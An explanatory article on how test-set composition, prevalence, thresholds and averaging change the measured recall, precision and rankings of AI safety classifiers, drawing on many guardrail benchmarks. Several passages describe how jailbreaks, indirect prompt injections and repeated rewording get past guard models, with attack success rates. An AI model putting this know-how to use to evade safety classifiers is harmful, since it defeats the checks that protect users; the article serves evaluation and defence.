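# How the choice of test data changes the measured robustness of AI safety classifiers

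## What a safety classifier test measures and how the test data enter the result

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail or guard model, labels a text, an image or a proposed action as harmful or harmless, so that the surrounding system can block or log what it flags. Developers place these classifiers around language models because models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes comply with them. Testers run a classifier on examples with known labels and count its mistakes. The error rates depend on the examples as well as the classifier, so the same classifier can look much better or much worse on different test data.

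A prompt classifier checks a user's message before the language model answers, and a response classifier checks the answer before the user receives it. The two tasks differ because a suspicious-looking question can have a harmless answer. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a program. If an AI system also takes actions, a classifier can check each proposed action. *EMBGuard* (2026) tests a guardrail of this kind for embodied agents. At each risky step, the guardrail receives the proposed action and a camera image from just before it, and returns a type of risk and a hazard. The agent takes this output into account when it proposes its next action.

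Most of the classifiers in published tests are fine-tuned guard models, which are language models that developers have trained further on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Rao and colleagues built theirs, WildGuard, by training Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 86,759 items. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared fourteen guard models with between 110 million and 20 billion parameters. A developer can also skip the extra training and prompt a general language model with instructions on what to flag. The instructions then become part of the classifier, and Rao and colleagues tried several prompts for GPT-4 before keeping the one that worked best. A third type, the probe, is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model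 computes while processing a text) instead of the text itself. A probe therefore takes little compute to run, but it works only with the model whose activations it was fitted to.

### The metrics on one table of counts

Suppose a tester has 2,000 messages, half of them harmful, and the classifier produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
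| Harmless | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful examples that the classifier flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The miss rate is the remaining 10%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless examples that it flags, 10 of 1,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are in fact harmful: 900 of 910, or 98.9%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. In counts,

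F1 = 2 × 900 / (2 × 900 + 10 + 100) = 94.2%.

The 990 harmless messages that the classifier correctly let through appear nowhere in that formula.

All of these numbers are measured at one threshold, the score above which the classifier flags an input. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall and the false positive rate can rise but not fall. Testers sometimes set a threshold implicitly when they decide how to count a classifier's labels. Qwen Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, returns "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and Harsh and colleagues had to decide whether to count "controversial" as safe or unsafe. Counting it as unsafe instead of safe raised the model's recall from 46.75% to 83.97%, which moved it from tenth to first in recall among the fourteen classifiers, and lowered its precision from 89.12% to 68.79%.

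AUC does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) expresses it as a count over all pairs of one harmful and one harmless example. If three harmful messages score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful message scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

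Calculating AUC across thresholds requires graded scores. If a guard model returns only a yes or a no, prompts with the same answer tie, and AUC equals the average of recall and one minus the false positive rate, which describes performance at a single threshold. This seems to have happened in Harsh and colleagues' comparison. For the guard model Nemotron Safety, their recall and precision figures imply an average of 0.730, and they report an AUC of 0.7302.

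### The same flags, averaged over different examples

Recall is an average over the harmful examples, each scored 1 if the classifier flags it and 0 if it does not. The false positive rate is the same average over the harmless examples, precision is the share of flagged examples that are harmful, and AUC is an average over pairs of one harmful and one harmless example. F1 combines precision and recall. So when the harmful examples come from several corpora (collections of texts, each gathered in one way), the overall recall depends on how many examples each corpus contributes.

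Harsh and colleagues' benchmark shows how far this can go. They pooled harmful examples from four public corpora. HarmBench and StrongREJECT consist of requests that a well-behaved model should refuse, BeaverTails of samples that people labelled by hand, and RealToxicityPrompts of naturally occurring text with automated toxicity scores. These are the results for Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter guard model:

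| Corpus | Harmful examples | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 103 | 92.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 154 | 92.9% |
| BeaverTails | 11,553 | 63.1% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 31,583 | 22.0% |
| All four pooled | 43,393 | 33.3% |

RealToxicityPrompts supplies almost three quarters of the harmful examples, so the pooled recall is close to the recall on that corpus alone. If each corpus counted equally, the same flags would give a recall of 67.5%, about twice as high. The finding that Llama Guard misses two thirds of unsafe content therefore mostly reflects its performance on RealToxicityPrompts.

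The choice of test data also changes how classifiers rank. Qwen Guard comes first on the pooled data and Llama Guard twelfth, but on StrongREJECT Qwen Guard's recall is 54.5% against Llama Guard's 92.9%. Harsh and colleagues describe the rankings as consistent across sources, which is hard to reconcile with these results. The harmless examples are even less varied in source, because all 35,938 come from RealToxicityPrompts, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Going by the paper's figures, Qwen Guard flags about 46% of them. The benchmark does not show whether it would flag a similar share of ordinary user messages.

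### Prevalence

The share of harmful examples in a sample, called its prevalence, affects some metrics even if the classifier's recall and false positive rate stay the same. Suppose the classifier from the table of counts, with its 90% recall and 1% false positive rate, runs on a million messages of live traffic (what users send to a deployed system), of which one in 1,000 is harmful. It flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8.3%, compared with 98.9% on the half-harmful test set. F1 drops from 94.2% to 15.1%.

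The general formula, with r for recall, f for the false positive rate and π for prevalence, is

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

When harm is rare, precision depends mainly on how f compares with π. At one harmful message in 1,000, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% before even half the flags were correct. Precision is lower still for weaker classifiers. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, a classifier with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate fell from a precision of 0.889 to 0.008 as prevalence fell from one half to one in 1,000. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, doesn't reveal this problem. In the live-traffic example, it rises from 94.5% to 99.0% as harm becomes rarer, and a rule that never flagged anything would reach 99.9%.

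AUC also does not show how precision falls when positives are rarer. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) compares two groups with the same 100 positive cases and the same distribution of scores within each class, but the second group has nineteen times as many negatives. AUC is 0.934 in both. Average precision, which summarises precision across thresholds, falls from 0.918 to 0.463. Someone who knows only the AUC, or only recall and the false positive rate, still needs the expected traffic to work out how many false alarms a reviewer will face.

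At the other extreme, a test set can contain only harmful examples. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) notes that precision is then 100% by construction. F1 therefore depends only on recall, r, and equals 2r/(1 + r). A classifier that flagged every input would score a perfect F1. Three of the four corpora in Harsh and colleagues' benchmark contain only harmful examples after filtering, so the F1 scores reported on them do not measure false alarms.

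### Inputs, prevalence and the definition of harm

A distribution shift is a difference between the texts a classifier was trained or tested on and the texts it receives in use. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) sorts these shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y changes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) refines that scheme.

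In a prevalence shift, also called a "prior probability shift", the share of harmful texts, P(y), changes, but the distribution of texts within the harmful and harmless classes, P(x|y), stays the same. For example, a company might move a classifier from a public chatbot to an internal tool where the same sorts of misuse occur a tenth as often. Recall, the false positive rate and AUC would stay the same, while precision and F1 would change. González and colleagues warn that a fixed P(x|y) is hard to achieve or verify in practice. When harmful texts become more common, it tends to be because one particular kind has. In Harsh and colleagues' results, Llama Guard catches 80.7% of violent content but only 20.5% of threats, so an increase in threats would raise prevalence and also lower overall recall.

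In an input shift ("covariate shift"), the texts change but the rule that assigns labels to them does not, so P(x) differs while P(y|x) stays the same. González and colleagues give the example of Twitter's 2017 decision to double the maximum length of a tweet, which changed the texts but not what counts as a positive opinion. A safety classifier would face a similar shift if it were tested on one-line questions and then used on long pasted documents, where a request for help with a poisoning would still be harmful. An input shift can raise or lower any metric, and the old test gives no bound on the size of the change.

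In a definition shift ("concept shift"), the same texts receive different labels, because someone has changed the policy, meaning the written definition of what counts as harmful. Moving a cut-off is enough, as González and colleagues point out: raise the score at which an example counts as positive and some positives become negatives though no text has changed. Harsh and colleagues ran very nearly this experiment. They had counted a text from RealToxicityPrompts as harmful if its toxicity score exceeded 0.5, and they repeated the evaluation with cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7. The results for Qwen Guard at the two ends were:

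| | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examples counted as harmful | 90.6% | 24.4% |
| Recall | 71.2% | 92.3% |
| Precision | 96.5% | 33.8% |
| F1 | 81.9% | 49.4% |

Qwen Guard's output was the same at every cut-off. The figures imply that it flagged roughly 53,000 of the 79,331 texts at both the lowest and the highest. Its recall rose for two reasons. First, raising the cut-off removed the lower-scoring RealToxicityPrompts texts from the harmful class. The figures imply that Qwen Guard caught about 89% of those that remained, compared with 67% of the larger group at 0.3. Second, texts from the other three corpora, which count as harmful at any cut-off, rose from 16% to 61% of the harmful examples, and Qwen Guard catches about 94% of them.

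Lower prevalence explains part of the drop in precision. If recall and the false positive rate had stayed at their values for the 0.3 cut-off, precision would have fallen to about 48%. The rest of the fall, to 33.8%, comes from the new definition, which also raised the implied false positive rate from about 25% to 58%. Harsh and colleagues defend their choice of 0.5 by saying that F1 peaks there, but in their own results F1 peaks at a different cut-off for eleven of the fourteen models. Qwen Guard's F1, for example, is 75.6% at 0.5 and 82.2% at 0.4.

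A pure definition shift does not change the incoming texts, so monitoring inputs cannot detect it. Detecting it requires texts freshly labeled under the new policy. Some tests now include a policy change. For example, *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) scores image guardrails on policy definitions held out of training.

In practice, a change of corpus rarely fits only one of these descriptions. Llama Guard's recall fell from 92% on HarmBench to 22% on RealToxicityPrompts. This is partly an input shift, since requests for dangerous help differ from naturally occurring rude sentences. The definition of harmful also changed, because people chose every HarmBench item as harmful, while RealToxicityPrompts used an automated score to label its items. The gap alone does not show how much each change contributed.

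### A different corpus and an attacker who adapts

Robustness means how well a classifier's error rates hold up when the inputs change, and writers on safety classifiers use the word for two quite different situations. The new inputs may come from a different corpus, assembled without the classifier in mind, or from an attacker who sees which messages are blocked and rewords them until they get through.

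A fixed test set can measure only robustness to a different corpus. Its miss rate is an average over examples written in advance. An attacker needs just one wording that gets past the classifier and still gets the harmful answer, and such a wording could exist for every request even when the average miss rate is low. Repeated attempts help even an unskilled attacker. If each rewording had an independent 10% chance of getting past the classifier from the table of counts, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 65% of the time, and at least one of twenty about 88% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may need fewer.

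The same is true when the test set contains attacks. Rao and colleagues ran WildGuard as a filter around a language model on 2,000 harmful jailbreaks (prompts worded to get a model to do what it is trained to refuse), and the share that succeeded dropped from 79.8% to 2.4%. But the 2.4% is an error rate on a kind of attack WildGuard was trained on. The adversarial prompts in its training data came from WildTeaming, a method for composing jailbreaks whose creators published it together with the corpus that supplied the test prompts. Also, nobody rewrote the test prompts after seeing which ones WildGuard caught.

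*Poly-Guard* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of an attack. Its attack test kept only harmful examples that all five guard models flagged in their ordinary form, so recall was 100% before any attack. The average attack success rate exceeded 60% against Aegis Defensive and LLM Guard, and 90% against Granite Guardian. An adaptive attacker could use the same attacks and try others, so these figures are best taken as a minimum for the examples tested. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on all corpora but one and tests on the one left out. *CorrectGuard* (2026) applies it with 13 held-out datasets to models that predict a guardrail's mistakes. This method is a stricter test of robustness to a new corpus, but it still involves no attacker.

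### From abusive posts to guard models

Researchers ran into these problems well before anyone built guardrails for language models. Some of the many earlier studies of hateful and abusive posts on Twitter and Reddit traced high scores to how researchers had sampled the posts. Elsewhere in machine learning, the same problem had so many names ("population drift", "changing environments", "fracture points") that Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote their 2012 paper largely to settle the vocabulary. In bioinformatics, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) showed how prevalence affects precision with a 20-item example. Reducing the number of positives from ten to five of the 20 items cut precision from 0.6 to 0.33, while recall stayed at 0.6 and the false positive rate at 0.4.

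Tests of language-model guardrails then settled on reporting F1 over several public sets, a practice that WildGuard's test helped establish in 2024. Rao and colleagues reported F1 on ten public benchmarks. Their results for OpenAI's Moderation API, a content filter that returns labels for toxicity, show that an average over such sets can hide large differences between them. On prompts, it scored 79.0 on OpenAI's own set, the best of any tool there, but 9.6 on HarmBench. Its average over five prompt sets was 41.8, the lowest in the comparison. If every HarmBench prompt is harmful, as Harsh and colleagues list them, an F1 of 9.6 corresponds to a recall of about 5%. Some of that gap must be a matter of definition, since a request for dangerous instructions need not contain anything toxic. Scores also depend on whether the classifier is checking prompts or responses. Llama Guard 2 scored 94.0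 on HarmBench's prompts and 77.8 on its responses. *PolicyShiftGuard*, from July 2026, still reports F1 on three image benchmarks, one of them in two splits, and averages the four scores.

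## Choosing the harmful examples

A tester first has to decide which kinds of harmful input the result should cover. The operator of a public chatbot may care mostly about openly harmful requests. For an assistant that reads its user's email, a more pressing danger is prompt injection, in which someone tries to redirect the model by hiding instructions in material it processes. If a test set includes both, the overall recall depends on the proportion of each.

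### The category mix

Suppose every harmful example belongs to exactly one category. If category k makes up a share s_k of the harmful examples and the classifier's recall in it is r_k, then

overall recall = s_1 r_1 + s_2 r_2 + … + s_n r_n,

where the shares add up to 1. For the test set itself this is plain arithmetic. It turns into a forecast when the tester swaps in the shares expected in use and assumes that recall within each category will carry over.

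The mix of harmful examples can affect which of two classifiers looks better. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guard model from Meta, with a probe that reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Each test of the probe used a corpus that was not in its training data. The first four rows below are measurements, with the probe's threshold set at 0.9. The last two rows apply the formula to invented mixes of harmful requests, jailbreaks and indirect injections (instructions that arrive in outside material such as emails).

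| | Llama Guard 3 | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on harmful requests | 97.4% | 64.7% |
| Recall on jailbreaks | 28.9% | 59.5% |
| Recall on indirect injections | 27.4% | 53.1% |
| False positive rate | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Overall recall, mix of 80/10/10 | 83.6% | 63.0% |
| Overall recall, mix of 20/40/40 | 42.0% | 58.0% |

Llama Guard leads by about 21 points on the first mix and trails by 16 on the second. If jailbreaks and injections make up equal shares of the rest, the ranking reverses when harmful requests are about 46% of the harmful inputs.

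The probe's slightly higher false positive rate does not explain the reversal. Fomin also set the probe's threshold to match Llama Guard's 3.0% false positive rate, and reports recalls of 63.9%, 55.6% and 60.4% at that threshold, which give 62.7% on the first mix and 59.2% on the second. However, recall on indirect injections rose from 53.1% to 60.4%. A stricter threshold cannot raise recall on the same scores, so the two sets of results must differ in something besides the threshold.

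Llama Guard's recall on injections is low partly because Meta designed it to judge the content of conversations. Fomin could not run Llama Guard on a fourth category, attacks planted in the results of an agent's tool calls, because its input format has no place for tool descriptions or results. The probe caught 91.5% of these attacks. Leaving them out of the overall recall gives them a weight of zero. If they made up a tenth of the harmful inputs in use and Llama Guard could not check them, its overall recall could not exceed 90%.

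Recall within a category is an average over corpora. The harmful requests in this comparison come from AdvBench (520 examples) and HarmBench (400). At the default threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 90.8% of the AdvBench requests and 42.8% of the HarmBench requests, so the category's overall recall of about 70% is far from the result on either corpus. For jailbreaks, recall was 78.6% on one corpus and 55.8% on another. A tester who gets the category shares right can still misestimate recall by a wide margin if the examples within a category come from the wrong corpus.

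### Shares taken from traffic

One way to set the shares is to estimate how often each kind of harm occurs in real conversations. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and proposed multiplying each category's failure rate by its prevalence. They illustrate this with refusal rates for Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Haiku and prevalences from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For a safety classifier, the miss rate would replace the rate at which the model fails to refuse requests.

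These are their inputs, scaled to a million messages, with the last column recalculated:

| | Harmful messages | Refusal rate | Not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 59,300 | 84.8% | 9,014 |
| Violence and extremism | 7,900 | 80.6% | 1,533 |
| Hate and toxicity | 1,400 | 95.1% | 69 |
| Self-harm | 500 | 97.8% | 11 |

Two of the published results do not follow from the formula. For violence and extremism, the paper gives about 11,500 failures per million messages, more than the 7,900 harmful messages it started with. For sexual content, it gives about 1,200 instead of 9,014. Correcting both results reverses the order of the two categories, but refusal rates between 80% and 98% still produce failure counts that differ by a factor of about 800.

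With these prevalences, sexual content would make up 86% of the harmful examples in the four categories and self-harm less than 1%. That mix suits a forecast of how many harmful messages get through, but a failure on self-harm would barely change the result, even though a single miss there may do far more harm. A tester can multiply each category's share by a severity weight if the weights can be justified. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and Yu and colleagues found a principled basis for the distinction in 14 of those.

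The formula also works only if the categories do not overlap. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, the category counts add up to 78,380 for only 43,393 harmful texts, so the formula cannot combine the recalls by category into an overall figure. The four corpora do not overlap, and applying the formula to them reproduces Qwen Guard's overall recall of 84.0%.

### How the common corpora came about

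Few testers write all their harmful examples from scratch. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 144 open datasets for language-model safety published up to December 2024. About half are handwritten, mostly by the researchers who published them. Very few contain natural conversations between users and language models. The catalogue also covers datasets on bias and moral values, so these proportions are only a rough guide to the datasets used to test classifiers.

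HarmBench, StrongREJECT and AdvBench are mostly lists of direct requests for something harmful. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *GuardSet-X* that these requests generally don't challenge a guardrail, because the wording often gives away the harmful intent. The lists also over-represent harms that researchers had already thought of. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 170 of the 210 benchmarks tested only predefined risks.

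Two studies can name the same corpus but test on different requests. Harsh and colleagues kept only 103 of HarmBench's 400 text behaviours, after removing 100 about copyright, 132 about cybercrime and illegal activity, and 65 about misinformation. They also kept only 154 of StrongREJECT's 313 requests. Fomin used all 400 HarmBench behaviours, so a classifier's recall on HarmBench in one of these studies is a poor guide to its recall in the other.

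Language models can produce harmful prompts in far greater numbers. Of the catalogue's 102 datasets from 2023 and 2024, 21 consisted entirely of prompts or questions written by models, most often a version of GPT-3.5. To build GuardSet-X, also called *Poly-Guard*, Kang and colleagues collected more than 150 policy documents, extracted over 1,000 rules from them, and prompted language models with weak safety training to write examples that broke each rule. They then used a second prompt to turn the harmful examples into harmless ones on the same topic.

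This procedure covers rules that a researcher writing from memory would probably miss, but it also includes violations that users may rarely commit, in wording typical of the models that wrote it. Templates carry a similar risk in a cruder form. One bias dataset in the catalogue has about 459,800 test cases, but all of them are built from 26 sentence templates and some 600 descriptions of people, so its size doesn't show that the cases are varied.

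Logged prompts contain real users' wording, but they reflect what the users of a particular service chose to try. ToxicChat contains prompts that people typed into a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that roughly 7% of the test prompts are toxic. That leaves about 350 harmful examples among the 5,083 prompts the firm used.

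Choosing logged examples because a classifier got them wrong can further distort the results. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) uses production traffic from Sangfor, a security company, for six of its nine test sets. The developers gathered harmful cases that their guardrail had let through and harmless ones that it had wrongly flagged, and added some difficult harmless cases where they had too few. The original guardrail was bound to score badly on its own mistakes, so a replacement that made just as many mistakes on other inputs would look like an improvement. The remaining three sets reproduce published jailbreaks to check that the gains do not depend on Sangfor's traffic. Test sets built from known misses also leave out harmful messages that nobody noticed.

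Contests supply attacks by people who are trying hard to succeed, but the organisers choose the goal. Mosscap contains 224,000 attempts to extract a password from a chatbot across eight levels of difficulty. LLMail comes from a Microsoft challenge in which participants hid instructions in emails. These datasets suit tests of defences against those particular attacks, but in a general test they over-represent the contest's objective and the tricks it rewarded.

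Recall can be misleading when all the harmful examples share a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), and *When Benchmarks Lie* may contain a case of this. Its extraction category consists of about 10,000 examples from Mosscap and a related contest, all with the same system prompt telling the chatbot to guard a password. Prompt Guard 2, a small attack detector from Meta, flagged 100% of them but only 37.3% of indirect injections. It may have recognised the attacks, or it may have reacted to the shared system prompt, in which case it would also flag an innocent question that came with that prompt. Recall alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

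Using several datasets doesn't guarantee a wider range of examples either. Of the 59 datasets from 2024 in the catalogue by Röttger and colleagues, 34 took some or all of their entries from older datasets, compared with 10 of the 43 from 2023. A tester who combines several recent datasets should check for shared texts before treating similar results on them as independent evidence.

### How far rankings move

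A classifier's position among its competitors can change completely from one corpus to the next. The table gives recall for four of the fourteen classifiers that Harsh and colleagues tested, with the rank among all fourteen in brackets:

| | RealToxicityPrompts | BeaverTails | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 80.1% (1) | 94.8% (1) | 54.5% (11) | 100% (tied 1) |
| WildGuard | 66.6% (4) | 93.1% (3) | 100% (tied 1) | 100% (tied 1) |
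| GuardReasoner | 39.7% (10) | 81.7% (8) | 98.6% (6) | 99.0% (6) |
| EthicalEye | 71.5% (3) | 30.8% (13) | 23.4% (13) | 6.8% (13) |

EthicalEye, a small classifier for toxic language, ranks third on naturally occurring text and second to last on everything else. It catches 92.3% of profanity but only 18.6% of violent content, so it seems to respond to offensive wording, which a polite request for help with a crime may not contain. It ranks eighth when all the examples are pooled because most of them come from RealToxicityPrompts. If each corpus had equal weight, EthicalEye would rank thirteenth, and Qwen Guard would drop from first to sixth.

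WildGuard, Nemotron Safety, MD-Judge and Granite Guardian rank in the top six on all four corpora, which gives some support to the paper's claim that rankings are consistent. Small differences on the smaller corpora mean little, since the gap between 99% and 100% on HarmBench is one example out of 103. Qwen Guard's result on StrongREJECT is too low to be sampling error, and it is strange because five other guard models caught all 154 examples and Qwen Guard caught everything in HarmBench. The paper suggests "dataset-specific biases" without tracing the cause, and a fault in that run is also possible.

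GuardSet-X varies the domain instead. Kang and colleagues tested 19 guardrails on policies from eight domains, some of them subdivided, for twelve sets of results. Recall for a single guardrail ranged widely:

| | Lowest recall | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 4 | 3.4% (GDPR) | 75.9% (cybersecurity) |
| LlamaGuard 3 (8B) | 7.5% (code generation) | 69.8% (cybersecurity) |
| LLM Guard | 33.1% (code generation) | 90.2% (cybersecurity) |
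| WildGuard | 50.3% (code generation) | 90.2% (GDPR) |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 54.6% (code generation) | 90.0% (cybersecurity) |

LlamaGuard 4's F1 ranges from 5.3 on the EU AI Act to 83.5 on cybersecurity. The low scores must come largely from mismatched policies, since a breach of data-protection law doesn't necessarily fall under any of the hazards Meta trained the model to flag. Even so, LlamaGuard 4 would be nearly useless to an operator who needs to flag such breaches.

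No guardrail always ranks first. Four share the twelve top F1 scores, and which of two versions of the same guardrail does better can depend on the domain. LlamaGuard 4 has higher recall than LlamaGuard 2 on messaging platforms (54.8% against 36.3%) but much lower recall on the GDPR (3.4% against 60.2%). Kang and colleagues report that results are consistent within a domain. This holds well for the three kinds of social media platform but less well for general regulation, where LLM Guard's F1 is 50.8 on the EU AI Act and 74.5 on the GDPR.

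### Averaging over a suite

Published comparisons often average F1 across several test sets, but they weight the sets differently. *ConsisGuard* (2026) weights each benchmark by its number of examples. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports a macro-average, which counts every benchmark equally, and attributes the practice to WildGuard. Artificial Analysis gave equal weight to WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest so that the largest would not dominate, in a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, whose guard models were among those tested. Weighting by size would have given ToxicChat 70% of the average and XSTest 6%. With equal weights, one XSTest prompt counts as much as eleven from ToxicChat. Neither method bases its weights on the inputs a deployed classifier will receive.

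Pooling sources into one large benchmark also sets weights, though less visibly. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combines nine sources and relabels them under one scheme of fifteen categories. Several language models check the labels, and people settle disputes. This deals with conflicting definitions of harm but leaves the weights uneven, since two of the nine sources supply half of the 32,460 examples.

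The choice of weights can reverse a comparison. These are three ways to calculate an overall F1 from the results that Harsh and colleagues report on their four corpora:

| | EthicalEye | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One F1 from all examples pooled | 63.5 | 46.8 |
| Average of four F1 scores, weighted by size | 64.3 | 39.4 |
| Average of four F1 scores, equally weighted | 41.3 | 75.6 |

The first two rows differ because F1 is a ratio, and averaging the ratios for each set does not give the ratio for the pooled data. F1 also depends on prevalence, so scores from different sets in a suite are not directly comparable. A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would have an F1 of 70.2 on a set with ToxicChat's 7% prevalence, 91.7 on XSTest, where 200 of 450 prompts are harmful, and 94.7 on a set with only harmful examples. An average of the three would reflect the composition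 of the sets as well as the classifier's performance.

An average is defensible if the weights match the expected traffic or how serious each kind of miss is. It is better to average recall and the false positive rate separately and calculate precision afterwards. The weights cannot reverse the ranking of two classifiers if one does at least as well as the other on every set. WildGuard's recall equals or exceeds DynaGuard's on all four corpora above, so no choice of weights could give DynaGuard a higher average recall, although WildGuard also flags more harmless texts.

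Developers who track one product over time can reasonably use a fixed average, since each category's weight stays the same from version to version. But the average can hide a decline in one category. On rules taken from Instagram's policies, the average F1 of the LlamaGuard series rose from 29.4 in the first version to 60.5 in the fourth. Between the third and fourth versions, however, F1 on hate speech, an important category for a social network, fell from 77.7 to 73.4.

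A table of recall by category lets readers apply their own weights. The lowest recall in the table is a lower bound on overall recall for any mix of those categories. With the figures from Fomin, Llama Guard's overall recall could be between 27.4% and 97.4%, depending on the mix, and the probe's between 53.1% and 64.7%. An operator with no idea what attacks to expect might prefer the probe because its lower bound is higher, even though Llama Guard is far better on harmful requests. The bound assumes that recall within each category will be the same on new examples, and the gap between AdvBench and HarmBench suggests that it may not be.

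Tables by category also have weaknesses. According to *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a guard model and its evaluation, datasets and models define harm categories so differently that fine-grained comparisons are unreliable. A category's score can also reflect the corpus its examples came from. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, all 173 examples of suicide and self-harm come from BeaverTails, while threats come mainly from RealToxicityPrompts, so the higher recall on self-harm may have as much to do with the source as with the subject. Showing the corpus and the number of examples beside each category lets readers see this and avoid giving too much weight to a worst score based on a few dozen examples.

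## Choosing the harmless examples and setting the threshold

A classifier can catch nearly every attack and still be unusable. Fomin tested a prompt-injection detector from Deepset that flagged 99.8% of harmful requests but also 82.4% of harmless prompts. Much lower false positive rates cause problems too, because most traffic is harmless. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's detector PromptGuard, at its default threshold, had a false positive rate of 2.9%, which they consider too high for practical use. Whether a classifier looks usable therefore depends on the harmless examples in the test, which testers take from four kinds of sources.

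### Four kinds of harmless example

General instructions are the easiest harmless examples to get. Dolly contains questions and small tasks that people wrote, such as a question about the difference between hardwood and softwood, while an OpenAI language model generated Alpaca's. Few of these prompts resemble attacks, which tends to lower the measured false positive rate. Developers also train classifiers on them, which can lower it further.

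Other collections, such as XSTest, with 250 prompts, and the later OR-Bench, consist of harmless prompts that look harmful. Researchers built both to measure how often language models refuse requests they should answer, and people who test classifiers then adopted them. These prompts show whether a classifier reacts to alarming words instead of the request. But because they were chosen for their alarming wording, the false positive rate on them doesn't estimate the rate among ordinary users.

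Specialists such as virologists and security engineers produce a third kind of harmless text, because they write about dangerous things for work. In *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, the biology software company LatchBio tested six guard models on 33 tasks with a concealed threat and 40 routine research tasks, with the data files pasted into the prompt. Llama Guard 4 flagged 25 of the threats and 22 of the routine tasks. Qwen3Guard flagged 14 routine tasks, and WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 11 each. Five of the six models flagged a gene drive against malaria, and four flagged an Ebola diagnostic test, so LatchBio suspects that disease names trigger the flags.

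This is a small test by a company with a stake in the result, run on its own benchmark. With 40 tasks, the 95% interval around Llama Guard 4's 55% runs from about 40% to 69%. The post also reports an overall accuracy of roughly 28% for Nemotron, although its figures for threats and routine tasks imply about 52%. Most of the guards have no category for biology, and the pasted gene sequences sometimes made WildGuard print repetitive text instead of a verdict. Still, the result is a good reason to include specialist prompts if specialists will use the system, because general instructions would not have revealed the problem.

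Live traffic most closely matches what a deployed classifier will receive, and public logs such as ToxicChat and WildChat can stand in for it. However, it is hard to tell which messages are harmless. Automated labels are cheap, but filtering by them can remove the examples a tester needs. For *PromptShield*, Jacob and colleagues took conversations from LMSYS, a collection of chatbot logs, and dropped any prompt to which OpenAI's moderation tool gave a toxicity score above 1%. This filter does little harm in a test of prompt-injection detection, but in a test of toxicity detection it would remove most of the harmless prompts that a classifier is likely to get wrong.

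### False positive rates by corpus

The effect of the harmless corpus can be very large. These are the rates for Fomin's probe on Llama 3.1 8B at the default threshold of 0.5:

| Harmless corpus | Prompts | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca (instructions) | 9,997 | 2.0% |
| SoftAge (prompt engineering) | 1,001 | 4.9% |
| 10k Prompts (mixed prompts) | 9,924 | 7.6% |
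| Enron (company emails) | 10,000 | 17.4% |
| All five pooled | 40,922 | 6.8% |

Each row comes from a separate probe of the same design, trained on everything except the corpus in that row. The gap between Dolly and Enron persists with other designs. A small neural network in place of the linear probe flagged 0.2% of Dolly and 18.9% of Enron, and a linear probe on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B flagged 0.2% and 13.5%.

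One likely reason is the training data. With Enron left out, most of the remaining emails came from LLMail and BIPIA, two collections of indirect injections, so a probe could have learned to treat the email format as a sign of attack. Fomin also found duplicate prompts across the harmless corpora, so a probe may have been trained on some of its test prompts, which would make the rates in the table too low.

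The pooled 6.8% applies only to this mix of corpora. A harmless set with nine Dolly prompts for every Enron email would give 2.1%, while one with nine Enron emails for every Dolly prompt would give 15.7%.

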